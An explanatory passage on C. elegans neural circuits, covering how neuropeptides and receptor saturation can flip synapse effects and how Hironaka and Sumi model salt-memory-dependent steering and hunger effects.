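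Chemistry can also override the sign that a synapse appears to have. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY, the class that integrates salt signals in the worm model, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. In many other pairs of neurons, the size and even the sign of the response varied between trials and animals. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* treats the worm's effective connections as changing with context and calls the anatomical wiring insufficient on its own.

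The mismatch may be smaller in a freely moving worm. Randi and colleagues immobilised their worms, which were already less active than normal because of genetic modifications. Their simulation also relied on assumptions about how neurons respond. The wiring still matters, since directly connected neurons were more likely than others to have a functional connection. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* links specific behaviours to groups of neurons found by simulating activity on the wiring diagram, although those groups differ from the ones in the measured signal map.

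Hironaka and Sumi suggest how one steering circuit could make a worm curve towards either higher or lower salt, depending on the concentration it was raised in. In their model, the worm stores its memory of that concentration in the amount of the transmitter glutamate that ASER releases at rest. AIY has an inhibitory glutamate receptor and an excitatory one that is probably much more sensitive. When the resting release is high, the sensitive receptor is saturated, so any further glutamate acts through the inhibitory receptor. When the resting release is low, extra glutamate acts mainly through the excitatory one.

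To simulate this, Hironaka and Sumi changed only the connections from ASER to AIY, from inhibitory to excitatory. Most of the simulated worms then steered away from the salt peak, but a few still curved slightly towards it. The mechanism remains a hypothesis, partly because they had to estimate the excitatory receptor's sensitivity from a related receptor.

The switch would also change what tracing finds in AIY. Before the switch, a rise in salt increases AIY's output and a fall decreases it, but afterwards both increase the output. If equal rises and falls had equal effects, AIY's output would then encode the size of a change but not its direction, a loss of 1 bit. Pooling worms raised at different salt concentrations would mix the two codes, so the analysis has to include a worm's history as part of its state.

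Hunger may act on the circuit's gate in a similar way. In starved worms, a neuropeptide inhibits the SMB neurons and steering weakens. Hironaka and Sumi reproduced the weaker steering by weakening both the connections from AIZ to SMB and SMB's connections to itself by just 10%.
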